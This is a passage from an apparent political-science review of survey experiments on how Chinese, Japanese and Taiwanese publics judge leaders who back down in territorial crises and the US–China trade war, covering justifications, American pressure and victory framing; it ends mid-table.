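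People who distrust a deal proposed by Japan may accept the same deal from a neutral mediator such as the United Nations, either because they think the mediator is fair or because a proposal from outside suggests that the compromise is reasonable. Mediation also means that the leader has not given in to Japan. But respondents may have supported mediation, or the arbitration that Chubb's respondents favoured, because they expected China to win, without being willing to give anything up. Most people in Weiss and Dafoe's survey expected an international tribunal to find at least partly for China.

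If the public approves of mediation because it trusts the mediator, support for the government should survive a disappointing result, but if people approve because they expect to win, the gain should disappear when the result disappoints them. An experiment could test this by telling respondents beforehand that the mediator was likely to favour Japan and measuring how much of the gain remained.

### The cost of war and China's peaceful identity

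Citing the harm to development works differently, because the government takes no further action and instead gives people a reason to think fighting would be a mistake. Some respondents who lean towards a hard line have probably not thought much about the harm it would do, and others may know about it but assume the government has overlooked it.

Chubb's survey supports the same conclusion. Support for sending troops fell by 13 percentage points over the Diaoyu Islands and 14 in the South China Sea when a question mentioned the harm this might do, according to The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014). Support for sending troops was also lower against Japan than in the South China Sea, even though Chinese people have far greater historical grievances against Japan. Chubb called this "rational nationalism", since Japan has a capable military and the United States might join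 in. The drops after the question about harm are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because asking separately about a policy's drawbacks can also lead respondents to give the answer they think the interviewer wants.

Development may be a particularly good justification in China because it is a source of patriotic feeling. In *The Sources of National Pride* (2024), Quek, Jiaqian Ni and Mengqiao Wang surveyed people in China and the United States and found that Americans' national pride rests largely on ideas, while Chinese people's tends to rest on material things. A leader who avoids a war to protect the economy can therefore claim to be defending something people are proud of. Quek and Johnston's comparison cannot show whether respondents in 2015 thought of it that way or were worried about their jobs.

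The appeal to a "peaceful identity" comes closest to a test of words alone. It involves no sanctions, mediator or estimate of what a war would cost, only the claim that a peaceful country does not fight over such things, yet approval rose. One possible reason is that the leader can still seem consistent, having gone back on a tough statement but kept to something China has long said about itself. The appeal also makes the retreat look like a choice rather than a defeat.

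The content of a leader's explanation for backing down matters, although simply giving one might also soften the public's reaction. Retreating under American threats has an obvious explanation, but it made the reaction worse. In Nguyen Cao's experiment in Japan, one of the five reasons the government gave had almost no effect.

Another possibility is that approval recovers because a good justification makes people worry less about their country looking weak. Kohama, Quek and Tago asked about reputation as well as approval. The strategies that reduced the leader's losses at home also reduced the damage that the public thought the retreat had done to the country's reputation. This fits the explanation, but the causation could run the other way, since people who approve of a decision for some other reason may persuade themselves that it did little harm.

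The same strategies generally did not repair the country's reputation abroad. A leader who uses them to recover support at home may therefore still face a rival who expects another retreat.

### Backing down under American threats

Approval fell below the baseline when a Chinese leader retreated under an American threat, especially among nationalists and hawks. Such a threat is a good reason to avoid a fight because it makes war more dangerous, so people should have been more forgiving of the retreat if they were only comparing the harm of war with the value of some small islands.

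Citing the harm to development raised approval and yielding to American threats lowered it, although both are ways of avoiding a damaging war. Respondents were evidently not judging only by how much harm a war would do. A plausible reading is that they also cared whether the leader had made the decision based on China's interests or had let the United States make it.

The comparison is imperfect because one cost is economic and the other military, and only one case mentions the United States. A better test would include a leader who says war with the United States would be disastrous when no one has threatened it. If approval rose in that version, the threat would be the cause of the lower approval in the original version, but if it fell, the thought of deferring to American power might be enough to lower approval.

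Other research suggests that military pressure can make the Chinese public more cautious. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* examined how the war in Ukraine and the Western response to it affected Chinese opinion about Taiwan. Western military actions reduced support for an invasion but had a negligible effect on support for milder military coercion. Western economic measures against Russia made only a marginal difference.

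This is compatible with Quek and Johnston because the two experiments measured different things. The likelihood of a strong Western response can make people less willing to start a war, yet they may still resent a leader who has publicly given in to it. Also, the West was not threatening China when it responded to the invasion of Ukraine, so Chinese respondents could learn from Russia's experience without anyone having told China what to do.

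Quek's own finding in *Untying Hands* (2022) is harder to reconcile. He studied what one side in a dispute can do to make it easier for the other side's leader to retreat, and found that reassurance, normative framing and counterthreats could all reduce what that leader loses with the public by backing down. A counterthreat may help because it shows the public that the opponent is more determined than anyone had thought, so a leader who retreats is responding to new information. The American threat in the Diaoyu scenario could have had the same effect, but it did not. Perhaps it matters that the threat came from Japan's ally rather than from Japan, or that it came from the country whose dominance Chinese nationalists resent most, but neither experiment settles this.

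However, Chinese people do not refuse every bargain that involves American power, and a compromise that pushes American forces further away differs from one made under pressure from them. A more recent poll, China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026), found that 43% of respondents, the largest group, supported negotiating over China's claims in the South China Sea if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States. The same share supported negotiating if the Philippines ended its mutual defence treaty with the United States altogether. Ending the treaty would be a much larger concession, so respondents seem to have reacted to the direction of the change rather than its size.

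### What the result means for American pressure

Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, an American strategy of pressing China to back down by making a crisis more damaging for it may leave those leaders less able to do so. This could well happen, but it does not follow from the fall in approval alone.

In the notation used earlier, a leader who has made a public threat fights when *w* > *c* − *a*, where *w* is the value of war, *c* the value of conceding and *a* the audience cost. An American threat changes both sides. It makes war worse by some amount *d*, and it makes conceding worse by the extra disapproval *e* that the experiment found. The leader now fights when

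***w* − *d* > *c* − *a* − *e***

so the threat makes a retreat more attractive only if *d* is larger than *e*. As an invented example, take a leader who values war at −10 and a retreat, with its audience cost, at −8. This leader would back down. If the United States makes a half-hearted threat that lowers the value of war to −13 but also lowers the value of retreat to −15, the leader will fight. If the threat is so serious that war is worth −30, the leader will back down after all and take the blame.

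Quek and Johnston's experiment shows that an American threat makes backing down more unpopular with the Chinese public. It cannot show how much the threat deters Chinese leaders, because that depends on how they judge American forces and intentions. Threats are most dangerous when they anger the public but are too weak to deter the government.

*e* should be small when the United States makes its threat in private, since people can only resent a threat they have heard about. A leader under private pressure could accept mediation or talk about development, and citizens would judge the retreat on those terms. It is less clear whether these explanations would still work after a public threat. Quek and Johnston compared each strategy with the baseline, but in a real crisis people would hear the government's preferred explanation alongside foreign reports that China had given in to the United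 States.

The people who most dislike yielding to the United States are probably also among the hardest to persuade. Samuel Chan and Quek, in *Managing Nationalism* (2024), tested devices that the Chinese government uses to contain anti-foreign sentiment. The devices made citizens more likely to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they did not always change how citizens felt about it. They had less effect on highly patriotic citizens, unless the government's attempt to persuade them was obvious to them. Patriotic citizens may take an obvious attempt as a sign of where the government stands and follow it, rather than resist it as one would expect. If so, a leader who wants nationalists to accept a retreat should openly ask for their support.

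### Peaceful identity is not the same as responsible power

Quek and Johnston tested a justification that appealed to China's "peaceful identity", and they use the same phrase when they summarise the finding. Their result therefore does not directly support the broader claim that Chinese leaders can excuse a concession by saying that China is acting as a responsible power. Li and Chen did not test that excuse, and neither did Weiss and Dafoe, whose narratives concerned future success and past humiliation. It was not among the reasons in Nguyen Cao's Japanese experiment either.

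The difference in wording could matter. Describing a country as peaceful supports restraint in almost any crisis, but a responsible power has duties to others that can require it to act. Li and Chen's respondents who wrote about a "responsible great power" saw the idea as a reason to condemn a retreat.

An appeal to responsibility would be especially awkward after a broken promise, since most people think being responsible includes keeping promises. *Reneging on Alliances* (2023), an experiment by Quek, Mark Souva and Weifang Xu on democratic leaders, suggests that an excuse that works for one kind of commitment may not work for another. Several ways of avoiding blame that work after a leader drops a public threat did not work after a leader abandoned an ally, although pointing to the costs of keeping the commitment did reduce the backlash. The Chinese public might therefore accept an appeal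 to responsibility more readily when China compromises over islands than when it pulls out of an agreement.

Gueorguiev, in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, concludes that Chinese internet users are not sensitive to moralistic rhetoric, which also casts some doubt on moral language in general. He suggests that American officials who want Chinese leaders to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine should stress the economic and reputational risks to China rather than its moral obligations. This fits the success of the appeal to development better than the success of the appeal to peaceful identity. His conclusion is compatible with the latter if people hear "we are a peaceful nation" as praise rather than as a moral demand. "Responsible power" combines praise and demand, because it treats China as a great power and also tells it how to behave.

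Researchers could test the phrase simply by repeating the Diaoyu scenario with one group given no reason, one reading about China's peaceful identity and one reading that China was acting as a responsible power. They would need a large sample, because the difference between two similar phrases is likely to be small. Reliably detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 1,600 people in each group.

### When another country has taken the territory

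In Quek and Johnston's scenario, no territory changed hands. China could back down and still have what it started with, a claim to islands that Japan controls. The case is harder when a government has to accept that it has lost land.

Nguyen Cao studied this in an online survey of 1,905 respondents in Japan in December 2021. They read that China had occupied part of the Senkaku Islands and that the Japanese government had at first taken a tough stance but later backed down. Political scientists call this kind of seizure a fait accompli, in which one country takes a small area and bets that the owner would rather lose it than start a war. One group of respondents read nothing about the government's reasons, and each of the other five groups read one reason. The table gives the share who approved and the average rating, on a scale from −2 (strongly disapprove) to 2 (strongly approve).

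| Reason for backing down | Approve | Change, in points | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| none given | 21% | – | −0.52 |
| China threatened war | 36% | +15 | −0.17 |
| retaking the island would cost many lives | 38% | +17 | −0.07 |
| China threatened economic sanctions | 22% | +1 | −0.45 |
| Japan would take China to an international court | 42% | +21 | 0.08 |
| Japan called for the United Nations to mediate | 35% | +14 | −0.14 |

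Four of the five reasons raised approval: the court case, United Nations mediation, the threat of war and the prospect of heavy casualties. Nguyen Cao calls the first two the most effective, but his figures support this only for the court case. Mediation raised approval slightly less than the threat of war or the prospect of heavy casualties did. With roughly 320 people in each group, chance could shift the gap between any two reasons by 7 or 8 points, so the survey can't reliably rank these four. It does show that all four did better than the threat of sanctions.

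Suing China may have been popular in Japan for the same reason that mediation was popular in China. Nguyen Cao suggests that the Japanese public believes it has the stronger legal case, and that suing is also a way of saying that China is in the wrong. Under either explanation, respondents approved of the government for continuing the dispute by other means, so their approval does not show that they had accepted the loss.

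He offers two explanations for the failure of the economic argument. People may have thought Japan could cope with economic pressure because it had done so before. In 2010 China restricted exports to Japan of rare earths, metals that Japan's electronics and car industries need. The restrictions hurt at first, but Japan eventually found ways round them. Or people may have cared so much about losing territory that economic costs hardly mattered to them. Neither explanation means that the Japanese care less about their economy than the Chinese do. Quek and Johnston's leader cited the damage that a conflict would do to development, which is a broader cost than a threat of sanctions.

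Yielding to a Chinese threat of war raised approval in Japan by 15 points, whereas yielding to American military threats lowered it in China. Japan's strong anti-war sentiment may explain the difference, as may the fact that Japan was threatened by the other party to the dispute rather than by that party's ally. The Japanese government also started with very little support after losing an island without explanation, so a real danger of war may have been the first sensible reason people were given for the loss. The contrast at least shows that people don't always punish a leader for yielding to threats.

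In a recent experiment in Taiwan about a seizure of Kinmen, a group of islands that Taiwan governs just off the Chinese coast, no justification removed the backlash. Removing disapproval is much harder than reducing it, and no justification removed the backlash in Japan either. Even in the court case version, 58% of Japanese respondents did not approve of their government's response.

### Territory, stakes and political systems

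The two Japanese experiments produced different results, although the country, political system and opponent were the same. Without any justification, 45% approved of backing down in Kohama, Quek and Tago's scenario, where China flew drones over the islands, and 21% in Nguyen Cao's, where China occupied one. This difference counts against concluding, from a comparison of one-party China with democratic Japan and Taiwan, that authoritarian governments find it easier to explain a retreat.

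The comparison is not randomised. Different people took part at different times and read different texts, so some of the 24-point gap may have nothing to do with the lost island. The gap is large, though, and a change of political system cannot explain any of it. Nguyen Cao interprets it as showing that leaders who retreat after a seizure lose public support over the lost territory as well as over the damage to their country's credibility and honour. That additional loss of support results from yielding.

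United Nations mediation seems to have helped about equally in both cases. It raised approval by around 15 points over the drones, from 45% to 60%, and by 14 points over the occupation, from 21% to 35%. If this holds more generally, people still respond to a good reason for backing down when territory is lost, but approval starts so low that the reason is no longer enough to win over a majority.

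The stakes could explain much of the remaining difference. Nobody lives on the Senkaku Islands, but tens of thousands of people live on Kinmen, and giving up territory is worse when fellow citizens live there. China also claims all of Taiwan, so people there may see the loss of Kinmen as the first step towards an invasion and reject the argument that retreating would avoid war. The Taiwanese and Japanese cases differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most.

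None of these experiments tested how Chinese citizens would react to losing something China already holds. The nearest equivalent would be a scenario in which another country seized one of the artificial islands China has built in the South China Sea and Beijing accepted the loss. Going by the Japanese results, approval would start far lower than in the Diaoyu scenario, and an appeal to China's economic development might do little to raise it.

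## Giving in to American economic pressure

Yue used the trade war that the United States began in 2018, in which Chinese citizens could watch the cost of refusing American demands grow, whereas people in a crisis over islands can only guess at the consequences of standing firm. In July 2018 the Trump administration, which accused China of unfair trade practices, put a 25% tariff on $50 billion of Chinese goods and threatened to tax another $200 billion.

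Yue surveyed 2,110 Chinese internet users in August 2018, while the second threat was still pending. The next survey, in January 2019, had 1,398 respondents, 1,012 of whom had also answered the first. By then a 10% tariff on the $200 billion had been in force for more than three months, and the two governments had agreed to a truce while they negotiated. The numbers below come from Yue's dissertation, where the results first appeared. *External coercion and public support* (Yue 2025), a journal article on the same surveys, reports the same main findings.

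### Four ways the dispute could end

Yue started from a simple bargaining model in which Beijing faces an American demand and makes up to three decisions. It first decides whether to pledge publicly to stand firm. If it makes the pledge, it can then concede in the talks or walk out. If it walks out, the United States imposes tariffs, and Beijing decides whether to concede or hold firm.

This gives four endings, and Yue randomly assigned each August respondent to read one. In the pledge, China said that most American demands went beyond its bottom line and that it would not give way. In the three endings where China conceded, the United States was very satisfied and dropped the additional tariffs. When China held firm, the United States was angry and kept them. Yue left out endings in which the United States backed down first, since people would just celebrate.

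Respondents rated the government's strategy from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). The table compares other respondents' ratings with those of people who read that China conceded at once.

| Ending | What citizens gain or lose in the model | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| concede at once | nothing (the baseline) | – |
| pledge firmness, then concede | the audience cost | +0.09 |
| pledge firmness, concede after tariffs | the audience cost and the damage from the tariffs | −0.14 |
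| pledge firmness and hold firm | a reputation for resolve, the damage from the tariffs, and the value of fighting on | +0.48 |

Because one group conceded without having promised anything, the experiment can separate the audience cost from the cost of yielding:

- **audience cost** = approval of conceding at once − approval of pledging and then conceding = −0.09
- **cost of yielding** = approval of holding firm − approval of conceding at once = 0.48

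The audience cost is negative because the government that broke its pledge was slightly more popular than the one that never made it. This difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error allows for an audience cost of at most about 0.03. The cost of yielding is much larger, at 0.48. It may include some effect of the pledge, because the government that held firm had also made one, and nobody read about a government that refused without a pledge. But the pledge alone earned so little approval that most of the 0.48 must come from the refusal. People preferred the refusal even though it left the tariffs in place.

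Yue also ran the analysis with a simpler measure, whether respondents were satisfied or not. Those results imply that the share of satisfied respondents was about 19 percentage points higher when China held firm than when it conceded at once, and about 24 points higher than when it conceded after tariffs.

Conceding after tariffs was the least popular outcome, 0.63 below holding firm. Respondents seem to have resented enduring tariffs in a dispute that the government then conceded. A government that will give in anyway would therefore lose less approval by conceding before the tariffs begin.

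In January Yue tested only the choices that remained once tariffs were in force. In the scenarios, China conceded, held firm while the existing tariffs stayed, or held firm while the United States prepared to put tariffs on all Chinese goods, worth about $500 billion. Holding firm was still more popular than conceding, but the gap had shrunk from 0.63 to 0.40, or from about 24 percentage points to 15. The threat of tariffs on all goods made little further difference. Yue suggests that people don't react much to the difference between two very large sums.

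The fall from 0.63 to 0.40 is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but a change in the text may explain part of it. In August, the text about a late retreat described the pledge, the collapse of the talks and the damage to China's economy. In January, it said only that China had made concessions, so the government looked less clumsy.

### Reputation for resolve against economic loss

After reading an ending, respondents also rated how tough China had looked to foreign observers and how events would affect the Chinese economy. Yue used these answers in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular belief. In its simplest form, the method multiplies two numbers:

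**effect through a belief = change in the belief caused by the ending × change in approval that goes with the belief**

Suppose that holding firm makes China look 1.2 points tougher, and that people approve 0.4 points more for each point of toughness. Then holding firm raises approval by 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48 points by improving China's reputation for resolve.

Yue also divided respondents into hawks and doves, using four questions about whether Americans keep their word, love peace, follow rules and fear China's rise. Hawks here are the roughly half of respondents with more hostile views of Americans, whatever they think about using military force. The table shows how each belief changed approval of holding firm, compared with conceding after tariffs.

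| | Reputation, August | Economy, August | Reputation, January | Economy, January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.47 | +0.01 | +0.48 | −0.20 |
| Hawks | +0.58 | +0.03 | +0.75 | −0.12 |
| Doves | +0.34 | 0.00 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

In August, respondents did not think that fighting on after the tariffs had arrived would hurt the economy more than giving up. By January they did, and this belief lowered approval of fighting on by about two-fifths as much as reputation raised it. When the United States was preparing to tax all Chinese goods, the loss was more than half as large as the gain from reputation.

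Yue describes the early economic effect as at most a fifth of the reputational one. That figure comes from a different comparison, between holding firm and conceding at once. In August, holding firm gained 0.44 through reputation and lost 0.09 through the economy. Conceding at once avoids the tariffs altogether, so some economic loss appears even in August.

Among doves in January, the gain from holding firm through reputation and the loss through the economy cancelled out. Doves rated holding firm about 0.16 higher than conceding, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Hawks rated it about 0.7 higher. A Chinese leader who conceded then would have lost a great deal of support among hawks, who made up half of the respondents, but little among doves, who made up the rest.

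These estimates depend on a strong assumption called sequential ignorability. Yue could randomly assign the endings, but not what people then believed. The estimates are accurate only if no unmeasured trait affects both the belief and the approval. For example, people who generally trust the government might be more likely both to say that it looked tough and to approve of it, so the belief and the approval would be correlated without one causing the other.

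The estimates barely changed when Yue added measures of nationalism and of attitudes to criticising the government. Yue also calculated that a hidden influence could eliminate the main results only if it produced a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 between the parts of belief and approval that the analysis leaves unexplained. That is a fair margin, but people answered these questions one after another on similar scales, and general goodwill towards the government might produce a correlation of 0.3. The exact sizes of the estimates are therefore less certain than the overall preference for firmness, which rests on random assignment alone.

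The growth of economic concern is easier to believe than any single estimate, because goodwill towards the government would probably distort both surveys in a similar way. The 1,012 people who answered twice show the same change, so it does not come from a different mix of respondents. When Yue estimated both effects together, the gap between holding firm and conceding after tariffs divided as follows:

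- **August:** 0.44 (reputation) + 0.01 (economy) + 0.17 (unexplained) = 0.62
- **January:** 0.40 (reputation) − 0.16 (economy) + 0.16 (unexplained) = 0.40

The economy therefore accounts for most of the fall in support for firmness. Yue thinks the unexplained part may reflect anger at coercion or a settled distrust of the United States.

Personal interests may matter too. In August, 18% of respondents said that losing access to American products would harm their daily lives. Among them, holding firm gained only about 0.14 points more approval than conceding at once, compared with 0.57 among everyone else. In January, such respondents approved of holding firm no more than of conceding. But these differences shrank and became unreliable once Yue took feelings about Americans into account, so they may exist only because people who would miss American goods also tend to like Americans.

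Yue's results also cast some doubt on the usual explanation of why a reputation for resolve matters, which is that a country that looks tough will face fewer demands later. Respondents in the August survey rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the United States was to force concessions from China on other issues, such as the South China Sea. The average was 6.25 and varied little with what they had read. Reading that China held firm lowered the rating by about 0.3 points compared with reading that it conceded at once, a difference that could be due to chance. This expectation explained only about 0.03 points of approval. Respondents evidently wanted China to look tough, but there is little sign that they expected toughness to prevent further demands.

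Yue looked for the same shift in more than 500,000 posts about the trade war on Weibo, a Chinese social network, from January to early December 2018. Posts about the economy became more common as the conflict went on, and posts about compromise rose during the first negotiations and again before Trump and Xi Jinping met in December. Angry posts about resisting the United States were most common in the first months. This pattern fits the surveys, but the Foreign Ministry and the nationalist newspaper *Global Times* also softened their language considerably during this period. Users may have been following the official tone, or censors may have removed posts that departed from it.

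### Why the broken pledge cost nothing

Li and Chen's respondents punished a government that dropped a threat or broke a promise, while Yue's respondents did not. Both experiments kept the outcome the same and varied only whether the government had committed itself first, so they should have measured the same thing.

The difference most likely comes from what the government did in each study's control group. In Li and Chen's study, it stayed out of a conflict between other countries, which gave people little reason for anger. In Yue's, it had just given in to the United States, a rival that most respondents distrusted. People already angry about that may become only slightly angrier when they learn that the government had earlier promised to refuse. This would support Snyder and Borghard's observation that anger over national honour depends little on explicit threats.

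The dispute was also real and ongoing, and Beijing had publicly refused to make concessions in March 2018. People who read about a government that conceded without having made a pledge may therefore have remembered Beijing's real one. If so, they were already punishing a broken pledge, and part of the disapproval attributed to yielding is an audience cost.

Yue considers this explanation and rejects it for two reasons. First, respondents who read the pledge thought China looked tougher, by 0.20 points, so they did learn something from it. Second, the effect of reputation stayed about the same from August to January, although Beijing kept making commitments during that time. The first reason shows that respondents noticed the pledge, but they could have done so and still have known about earlier ones. The second is more persuasive, though the change of wording between the surveys weakens it.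 Repeating the experiment with a demand Beijing had said nothing about would be a better test.

Yue instead favors the explanation that the Chinese public takes tough talk at "face value". In a separate exercise in January, respondents compared pairs of invented negotiating strategies and chose the one that looked tougher. An official statement about defending China's core interests made a strategy look tougher by about as much as a plan for tariffs or limits on American investment did. In August, respondents also approved more of the government when they read that it had ordered more media coverage of the confrontation with the United States. Approval rose no further when they read that it had also allowed protests and boycotts.

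This is close to what Weiss and Dafoe found about bluster, and the approval gained from tough words may have hidden a penalty for going back on them. Yue's mediation estimates are evidence against this. About 0.09 points of approval came from China looking tougher, and almost no effect remained that could be a penalty.

Weiss and Dafoe found that the government loses approval when it fails to act on explicit threats, and Yue's pledge was also explicit. The kind of commitment may explain the different results. A threat to use force leaves little room between acting and not acting, but people expect negotiators to open with demands they will later relax. The Chinese text of Yue's vignette said China had made "some" concessions on most of the American demands, and these concessions ended the additional tariffs. Respondents could have seen this as ordinary haggling, whereas the government in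 Li and Chen's invasion story got nothing for its retreat.

The two studies are easiest to reconcile if Chinese citizens dislike broken promises but dislike yielding to the United States much more. Researchers could test this by using a single dispute and separately varying whether the government makes a pledge and whether it concedes. Yue's design includes every combination except the one in which the government makes no pledge and refuses to concede.

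If Yue is right, the American government learns little from a public Chinese vow to resist tariffs. A leader who concedes will lose support with or without the vow, so making it doesn't commit the leader to resisting. The government would learn more from how the Chinese public sees the demand and how much harm it expects from refusing.

### What people infer from American pressure

Pressure can also change what people think of the policy a foreign government wants. Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg studied this in *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion* (2020), using a survey experiment on China's currency. American officials had long complained that China kept its currency cheap, which helps Chinese exporters but makes foreign goods more expensive for Chinese consumers. A change of policy would therefore help some people in China and hurt others.

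The experiment compared three ways in which an American threat might affect support for such a change. It might alter people's interests, because refusing now brings punishment. It might stir their national identity and make them want to resist. Or it might give them new information about who would gain from the change. Gueorguiev and colleagues found strong evidence for the last explanation, that threats can reduce support for a policy by changing people's beliefs about who wins and loses from it.

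Few people have firm opinions about exchange rates, so someone who hears that the United States is threatening China over its currency may conclude that the change Washington wants must be good for Americans and therefore probably bad for China. They could reach that conclusion by guessing why another government wants the change so badly, even if their pride isn't hurt.

How a Chinese leader can reduce opposition to a concession depends on why people oppose it. If they think it would humiliate the country, evidence of its benefits may not help much. But if they have inferred from American pressure that China would lose, officials can show them which Chinese workers or consumers would gain. This should work best for technical policies, because people already have opinions about issues like the Diaoyu Islands before the United States makes a threat.

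American pressure can also affect Chinese opinion on more than the policy in dispute. In *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, Steinberg and Tan (2022) report three survey experiments in China between 2019 and 2021 that reminded some respondents of American trade barriers. The reminders reduced support for free trade each time, and parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. A wish to retaliate against the United States explained only a small part of the drop. Steinberg and Tan think that people who feel badly treated by one partner become less willing to cooperate with anyone, a pattern they call generalized reciprocity. A tariff meant to open China's market could therefore make the public less willing to open it to any country.

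They also point out that average support for free trade fell steeply between the first survey, in April 2019, and the second. During that time, the United States escalated the trade war by raising tariffs in May and restricting sales to the telecommunications company Huawei. Other events could have contributed to the fall, but it suggests that the effect is not limited to reminders in a questionnaire.

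An American demand can make a particular concession unpopular without making people more hawkish in general. Gueorguiev surveyed Chinese internet users twice in 2021 and concluded that their hawkishness, which he defines as pessimism about cooperation, reflects conditions inside China more than pressure from outside. Most respondents saw relations with the United States as competitive but manageable.

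### How people want Beijing to answer tariffs and chip controls

The trade war flared up again in 2025, and more recent polls suggest that the Chinese public is willing to fight it. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026) describes a China Pulse survey of 2,506 adults between late October 2025 and 1 January 2026. If the United States started another trade war, 62% wanted their government to retaliate even if retaliating harmed China's economy. People over 40 were somewhat more likely to favor retaliation than younger people (63% against 57%), although younger Chinese people are usually more hawkish.

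Respondents could choose several ways to respond to American tariffs. The most popular, chosen by 66%, was restricting exports of rare earths, whose world supply China dominates. Tariffs on American goods came next, at 58%. Only 35% wanted subsidies for the industries that American tariffs had hurt, and 25% wanted restrictions on Americans living in China.

In a separate question, respondents chose how China should respond if the United States kept restricting exports of advanced computer chips. Restrictions on rare earths were the choice of 40%, while 35% preferred more investment in China's own chip industry, 21% getting round the controls through other countries, and 4% negotiating with the United States.

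The four answers add up to 100%, so the 4% includes only people who put negotiation first, and others may also support talks. In the same survey, 57% expected the trade conflict to end in a balanced agreement with low tariffs on both sides, while 5% expected China to make great concessions. Many people may see retaliation as the way to get a fair deal, especially since, in the Carter Center's view, rare earth restrictions had already worked for China in 2025.

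That experience may be why the public seems more combative than Yue's respondents did in January 2019. Yue's respondents had spent months watching the United States impose tariffs, while those in the later survey had seen China use a powerful weapon of its own. In the later survey, 49% thought China's economy would keep growing even if both sides kept high tariffs. If people expect holding firm to do less harm, a leader should lose more approval by conceding. But the poll cannot measure that loss of approval, because it did not ask anyone to judge a government that had conceded.

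It is easier to say one would accept harm to "the economy" than to pay higher prices. Morning Consult's *Chinese Consumers Aren't Gung Ho About the U.S. Trade War* reports that 58% of Chinese adults supported keeping China's tariffs on American imports. But when asked whether Beijing should reduce the tariffs if that would lower prices, 40% said yes and 35% said no.

An actual agreement also seems to change public opinion. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports a telephone poll of 1,002 people conducted between April and June 2025. On 12 May, during the poll, the Chinese and US governments announced that they would reduce their tariffs. The share of respondents who favoured a policy of friendly cooperation with the United States rose from 18% before the announcement to 28% after it, and the share who saw the United States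 as a friend rose from 13% to 20%. The respondents before and after were different people and were not randomly assigned, but both changes are larger than chance would usually produce.

In the same poll, 71% said that trade with the United States strengthens China's national security. *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, by Dong, Kafura and colleagues, also reports that respondents wanted China to pursue global free trade. These findings are consistent with Steinberg and Tan's experiments, which show that reminders of American trade barriers reduce support for trade. The experiments do not show that support is low to begin with.

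The May 2025 agreement reduced tariffs on both sides, so people had little reason to see it as a surrender. Yue's August respondents, comparing possible terms for ending the trade war, had similarly preferred that both countries open sensitive industries to each other's investors rather than that only the United States do so.

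## Victory claims and matched concessions

In mid-May 2025, the United States and China agreed to pause their tariff war. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods to 30%, and China cut its tariffs on American goods to 10% (The Diplomat, 2025). *China Is Winning Trump's Trade War* (Liu, 2025) describes how Donald Trump promoted the stopgap measures from the talks in Geneva and London as a deal that benefited America, while China thought it had withstood the pressure and was winning.

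Most of the justifications that Quek and Johnston tested were things a Chinese leader could say or do alone. But how much public approval the leader loses by conceding can also depend on what the American government says about the settlement and what it gives up.

### Calling a retreat a victory

A win frame is an official statement that presents a retreat as a success. A government that lifts its tariffs might say that its firmness forced the other side to negotiate, or that its own consumers will now pay less. A leader who instead justifies backing down by citing the harm war would do to development admits giving something up and explains why it was worth it.

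Koo and Quek (2024), in *Win-Win Deescalation*, tested win frames in an experiment during the trade war. They found frames that could make people feel that China had won and reduce the public support the Chinese government lost by de-escalating. They use "win-win deescalation" to mean that one government wins because the other backs down, while the one that backs down also wins in the eyes of its own citizens because they accept its account of what happened.

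Koo and Quek's frames changed respondents' sense of winning as well as their approval, which suggests that some people believed what the government said. Approval alone would not show this. Weiss and Dafoe's respondents approved of tough talk that led to nothing, so people might also reward a government for sounding confident even if they don't believe what it says.

The American government can also use the same frames. Koo and Quek found that this could undermine the Chinese government's effort to de-escalate, even when the United States backed down. Suppose Washington drops its tariffs and China gives up nothing. Chinese citizens have good reason to be satisfied, and Beijing could use the opportunity to end the conflict. But if the American president then claims a great victory, some Chinese people may wonder what China has lost, which makes the settlement harder for Beijing to defend.

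There are at least two possible reasons for this. People may see a trade war as a contest with one winner, so that an American victory has to be a Chinese defeat. Or the American claim may lead them to suspect that their own government has made a concession it has not disclosed. Gueorguiev and colleagues found that Chinese respondents drew conclusions of this kind from American threats over the currency. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying how specific the American claim is. A vague boast contains no information about the terms, so if it did as much damage as a detailed one, the first explanation would be more likely.

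Quek and Yeung (2026), in *Deescalating a Trade War*, describe an earlier experiment in which they asked 850 Americans in August 2018 about a proposal to remove import limits, which would benefit both the United States and its trading partner. Support fell by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the text added that Chinese citizens would gain significantly more than Americans. When the partner was an unnamed country, support fell by only 0.29, which could be due to chance. If Chinese people similarly dislike the United States gaining more, an American president who boasts of getting the better deal gives them a reason to oppose it.

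Both leaders nevertheless have a reason to boast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that claiming victory gains a leader 10 points of approval at home and loses the other leader 6. If both claim victory, each gains 4 points overall. But if each claim loses the other leader 12 points, both end up 2 points down, and a leader who kept quiet while the other claimed victory would be down 12. They would then need to reach an understanding, probably in private, about what each will say. They might also avoid the problem by claiming different things, since the damage that Koo and Quek found came from the United States using the same frames as China.

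Many Chinese people may not need a victory. Most respondents in the Carter Center's survey expected a balanced agreement. The most common answer, given by 45%, was that the two sides would reach one because the tariffs were too costly for both. A government could give the same reason without claiming victory. But 29% expected the United States to make great concessions, and a balanced agreement could disappoint them.

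### How a rival can make it easier to back down

A foreign government that wants Beijing to concede could do more than avoid boasting. In Fearon's mechanism, which political scientists call "tying hands," leaders make a public threat that would hurt them politically to abandon. Quek asked whether the other side can untie their hands. In the earlier example, a leader who faced an audience cost of 15 would rather fight (−10) than retreat (−15). If the rival can say something that reduces the audience cost to 8, the leader will retreat (−8) rather than fight.

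Quek tested this on 1,531 Americans, reusing the version of Tomz's invasion story in which the president makes a verbal threat and then sends no troops. The appendix to *Untying Hands* gives the text. One group read only this story. Five other groups also read a sentence between the threat and the retreat. It came from the attacker in three groups, and from the United Nations or military experts in the other two.

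The table shows how each sentence changed the odds that a respondent gave a higher rating, where a value of 1 means no change. The odds are the share of people who gave at least a certain rating divided by the share who gave a lower one.

| Sentence added to the story | Approval of the president's handling | Effect on America's reputation |
|---|---|---|
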